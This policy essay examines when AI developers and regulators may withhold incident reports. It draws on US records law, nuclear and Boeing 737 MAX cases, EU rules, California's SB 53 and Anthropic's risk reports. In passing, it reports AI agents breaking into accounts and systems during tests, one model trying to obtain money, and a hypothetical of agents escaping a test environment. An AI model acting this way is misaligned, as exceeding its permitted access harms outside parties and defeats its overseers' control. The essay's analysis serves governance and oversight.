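A security reason for withholding an incident can expire, as an example in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Announcing the gap while it was open would have told that person which jobs gave access to unfiltered models. By August, Anthropic had closed the gap, and publication could prompt other developers to check for the same mistake.

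Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge, because the company knows best what information its rivals would pay for. During an ongoing investigation, the investigator's leads need protection, but a company that cites the investigation to justify withholding its own facts may only be protecting itself in court.

No one cites embarrassment as a reason for withholding information about an incident, so a company that is embarrassed has to give a different reason. One way to detect this is to check whether the company publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering. A developer that advertises how often its monitoring catches misbehaving agents can't easily call that figure a trade secret after it gets worse.

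### The nuclear industry's private reports

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but the agency can withhold records that fall under any of nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any "privileged or confidential" business information that an outsider has given the government. The Act does not define "confidential," and courts have disagreed about its meaning for fifty years. The most relevant case for AI concerns safety reports that the nuclear industry wrote about itself.

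After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make their plants safer. INPO encouraged plant employees to speak candidly about what had gone wrong and circulated the resulting reports to its members. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports from the NRC, which refused to release them.

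At the time, courts used a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*. A company's information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The NRC argued that employees would be less frank if the public could read the reports. A trial judge agreed, but in 1987 an appeals court sent the case back for evidence about how disclosure would affect the reports' quality.

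Experienced staff from the NRC and INPO then testified in writing that candor depended on secrecy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990) sets out the consumer group's answers:

- Plants already had to send the NRC reports of certain events, which the public could read. These often revealed human error, and the NRC and INPO conceded that they were truthful as far as they went.
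- Employees had more to fear from their employers than from the public, and INPO's reports did nothing to hide them from their employers.
- The NRC could obtain the reports by subpoena, or hold up a plant's license until it got them.

In response to the second point, INPO said that its reports never led to discipline. If so, employees may have spoken freely because nobody punished them, which would fit the evidence from aviation.

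The judge thought testimony could not settle in advance whether disclosure would make the reports less candid. The NRC won anyway, because INPO would certainly stop handing over its reports if they were disclosed, and the NRC would have to fight for them. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that secrecy makes reports franker, and shows only that the regulator and the industry believed it does.

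The full D.C. Circuit ended the case by upholding the refusal in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must provide, but ruled that information they give voluntarily is confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public, without anyone having to prove harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the court reasoned that the government's main interest in volunteered information is in continuing to receive it, while its interest in information it can compel is in its reliability. Four of the eleven judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court.

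The distinction is logical, but it rewards an industry for volunteering what a regulator might otherwise demand. It also let the public learn the facts of many events from the compulsory reports, while the analysis of their causes stayed private. The Patient Safety Act makes a similar division for hospitals, which is reasonable as long as the compulsory reports are complete enough.

The private channel also led the NRC to publish less of its own work. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period, so it dropped roughly 6% of the notices it could have issued. One of the dropped notices would have described relief valves with improper settings at three plants. NRC staff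 considered a second warning unnecessary duplication, which was true for the plants but not for people living nearby, who had not received INPO's warning. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) lists the recommendation as implemented. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake if it left warnings to an industry exchange.

INPO also wrote evaluations of individual plants. NRC inspectors had to read these but could not take possession of them or base regulatory action on them. An official who reads a document at a company's office and leaves it there may create no record that a citizen can request. If AI regulators inspect logs on a developer's premises, the public could be unable to request those logs under records law, even though no one decided that they should be secret.

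Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the consumer group compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants, and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas that INPO evaluated. The group was campaigning for tougher regulation, and INPO's standards went beyond the legal minimum, so the NRC did not have to act on every INPO criticism. But nobody could have made or disputed the comparison without both sets of documents.

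### Food stamps and the Boeing 737 MAX

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) removed most of the difference between voluntary and compulsory reports. A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each store took in food stamps, but the government had promised the stores that it would keep those figures private. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, with no need to show substantial competitive harm. It also saw no persuasive reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory information. Three of the nine justices dissented in part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). They would have required proof of some harm.

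A 2016 amendment to the Act still bars agencies from withholding a record unless they can foresee that releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how much this requires when the record contains business information.

The public had an especially strong claim to information after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about software that could push the plane's nose down, and pilots' manuals did not mention the software. While the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, the passengers' group Flyers Rights requested the documents the agency was relying on. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Six aviation safety experts supported the request in court.

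The appeals court sided with the FAA in the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). Three parts of the ruling matter for AI:

- **Promises of openness.** The FAA's head had promised "transparency," and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen." The court held that such general statements did not commit the FAA to releasing particular documents.
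- **The agency's own words.** Some of the documents contained the FAA's comments on Boeing's work. The FAA could withhold these too, because they would have revealed Boeing's information.
- **Partial release.** Boeing argued that even a table of contents could give rivals a "roadmap" to its methods. The court accepted the FAA's explanation that further releases would yield only meaningless fragments.

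The trial court had also ruled that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Under American records law, an agency can therefore refuse a request because a company customarily keeps the information secret, without anyone weighing the public's need for it, even after the company has deceived its regulator.

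The case does point to a way of keeping reports open. The FAA accepted that a company can't expect confidentiality if it hands over information after the government has explicitly said it will publish it. An AI agency could therefore print on its reporting form which answers it will release and when. This would work best for compulsory reports, since a company could leave a voluntary form blank.

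### An overriding public interest

European Union Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to documents that EU institutions hold, requires them to refuse a request if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exceptions for public security and personal privacy have no such override. The institution must release any part of the document that no exception covers. An exception lasts only as long as the document's contents justify it, and normally no more than 30 years.

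The test is hard to pass because European courts want a specific reason why the public needs the document, and a general appeal to openness seldom succeeds. The courts also let institutions presume that files from some kinds of investigation are confidential. Someone who asked for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would have to overcome the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, and the Commission could also cite the AI Act's confidentiality rule. But OpenAI said its agents entered accounts on four outside services, so the requester could argue that people who use those services have a reason to know which services they were.

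California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from records requests. Members of Congress have tried asking a company directly. In an August 2026 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they asked Anthropic to release the logs of break-ins that its models had carried out during tests. Anthropic replied, but a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that it had not fully answered. The members wanted to know how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it had come, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic discovered in August that there had been four. The members could ask about the total because Anthropic had published the number of test runs it had searched. But a letter from individual members has no legal force, so Anthropic could choose which parts to answer.

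### Gaps in published risk assessments

SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause does not name anyone who may check that text, although the attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand it.

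Anthropic says it removes text from its risk report on a model called Mythos Preview if the text would make misuse more likely, or if it is commercially sensitive and the public would not benefit enough to justify releasing it. The second ground is broader than SB 53's ground for trade secrets, because plenty of commercially sensitive information is not a trade secret. Anthropic also commits to weighing the public's interest, which European law requires and Exemption 4 does not, but the company makes that judgment itself.

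Anthropic's reports differ in how much readers can learn about what is missing. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text in its pilot report, and METR found the redactions justified on balance. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It shared an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that the public version left out. Readers of these reports knew that an outsider had seen the redacted text. In a broader risk report that month, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title. The table of contents shows only that it came between a list of protection levels and a section on protecting the models from theft.

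The August 2026 report left out more. Anthropic gave a version of its model Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and told it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in the draft. The review, which took 24 minutes according to The Next Web, found that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not add the account.

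A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged. The review was still useful because the public now knows that an important incident is missing and can ask for it. Readers may not notice omissions that nobody points out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it."

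The most serious gap in the February risk report was a risk Anthropic had overlooked, not information it had redacted. The biological filters were off at the time, but the report did not cover the contractors' platforms because Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk. In August, it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low." Rules about redaction don't address risks a company has failed to examine, which is a reason to let outsiders question a report's scope as well as its deletions.

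### An anonymous summary of one incident

California's yearly summary of critical safety incidents must be anonymized and aggregated. That is difficult when there are so few companies. Suppose the law covers five developers, and newspapers have widely reported that agents belonging to company A broke into a hospital's network. A reports the incident and the other four have nothing to report. The state could write:

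- "One incident, in which agents entered a hospital's network." Everyone knows this is A.
- "One incident." Everyone still assumes it is A, because they have heard of no other. They also learn that the other four companies reported nothing.
- "Fewer than five incidents." This no longer reveals that A filed a report, but it would have been just as true if nobody had.

Suppose that company B has also reported an incident, which no outsider has heard about. The public learns something new from the statement "Two incidents, at two companies", and B still has some protection, because readers can narrow the second incident down only to four companies. A rival such as company C can narrow it down to three, because it knows that it reported nothing. C, D and E come under suspicion along with B, although they have done nothing wrong.

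Combining several years of reports would hide the companies better but delay publication. Dropping anonymity where it protects nothing would make more sense. When an incident is already public, the state could name the company and publish every part of its report that there is no valid reason to withhold. SB 53 does not allow this in its summary, so lawmakers would have to change the law.

For incidents that are still secret, the state could publish the cause without describing the event. Suppose B's agents escaped because a test environment had an unintended internet connection. The state could ask all five developers to check for the same fault, then publish that three of them found it. Other companies that test AI agents would know what to look for. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, and six if readers already know that A is one of them, so the figure would not reveal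 who the others were. If all five had the fault, the figure would identify them all without singling any out. The state would need the developers' cooperation or the power to require answers.

### Who should decide

The same passage may stay secret or become public depending on who makes the decision.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It knows what is dangerous or valuable | It hides what is embarrassing |
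| The agency that holds the report | It can compare several companies' claims | It defers to the company, or protects its own record |
| An independent reviewer | It has less to gain from secrecy | It lacks access, expertise or the power to publish |
| Nobody; release is automatic after a fixed time | No one can stall | It releases dangerous details too early and harmless ones too late |

The 737 MAX case illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of having an agency decide what to withhold. FAA staff examined Boeing's objections to release and rejected some, and Boeing gave way on those, but the staff accepted the vast majority. Where the documents contained the FAA's own comments, the agency was also deciding whether outsiders could judge its work.

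Anthropic has taken a step towards independent review. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps govern it, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, although METR later reviewed two sections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own safety rules, covers redactions and external review separately. If a reviewer can criticize a redaction but not reverse it, the company still makes the final decision.

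Timed release and independent review would work better together than alone, because each reduces the other's main weakness. The procedure could be:

1. The company gives a reason for each redaction and a date on which it expects the reason to end.
2. The agency publishes the redacted version at once, with the reasons and dates.
3. On that date the passage becomes public, unless the company persuades an independent reviewer that the reason still holds.
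4. The reviewer publishes how many extensions each company has received, and on what grounds.

The company would then have to argue for continued secrecy, whereas under the Freedom of Information Act a citizen has to know what to ask for and may have to sue. Instructions for making a weapon could stay secret through repeated extensions, while a description of a software flaw would come out soon after the fix. SB 53 already requires companies to justify redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years, so California could start by having the reviewer examine whatever is still secret then.

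Companies might report less if they knew that everything would eventually become public. We can use the earlier model of the decision to report to estimate roughly how long a delay they would want. Under its invented figures, a company with a 10% chance of exposure will report if the loss from reporting is no more than about 10% of the loss from full publicity. Suppose the loss from publicity shrinks by 40% with each year of delay, as people lose interest. Publication after four years would still cause 13% of the original loss (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), so the company would stay silent. After five years the loss would be about 8%, and the company would report. The real rate of decline is unknown, and the calculation again assumes that if the story gets out early, a company that reported fares better than one that stayed silent.

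A five-year delay would also weaken companies' motive to prevent incidents, and some victims would lose their chance to sue before they knew they had a claim. So the delay should apply only to material such as a company's analysis of its own mistakes. Victims need notice within hours or days, and the public needs the basic facts while the models involved are still in use.
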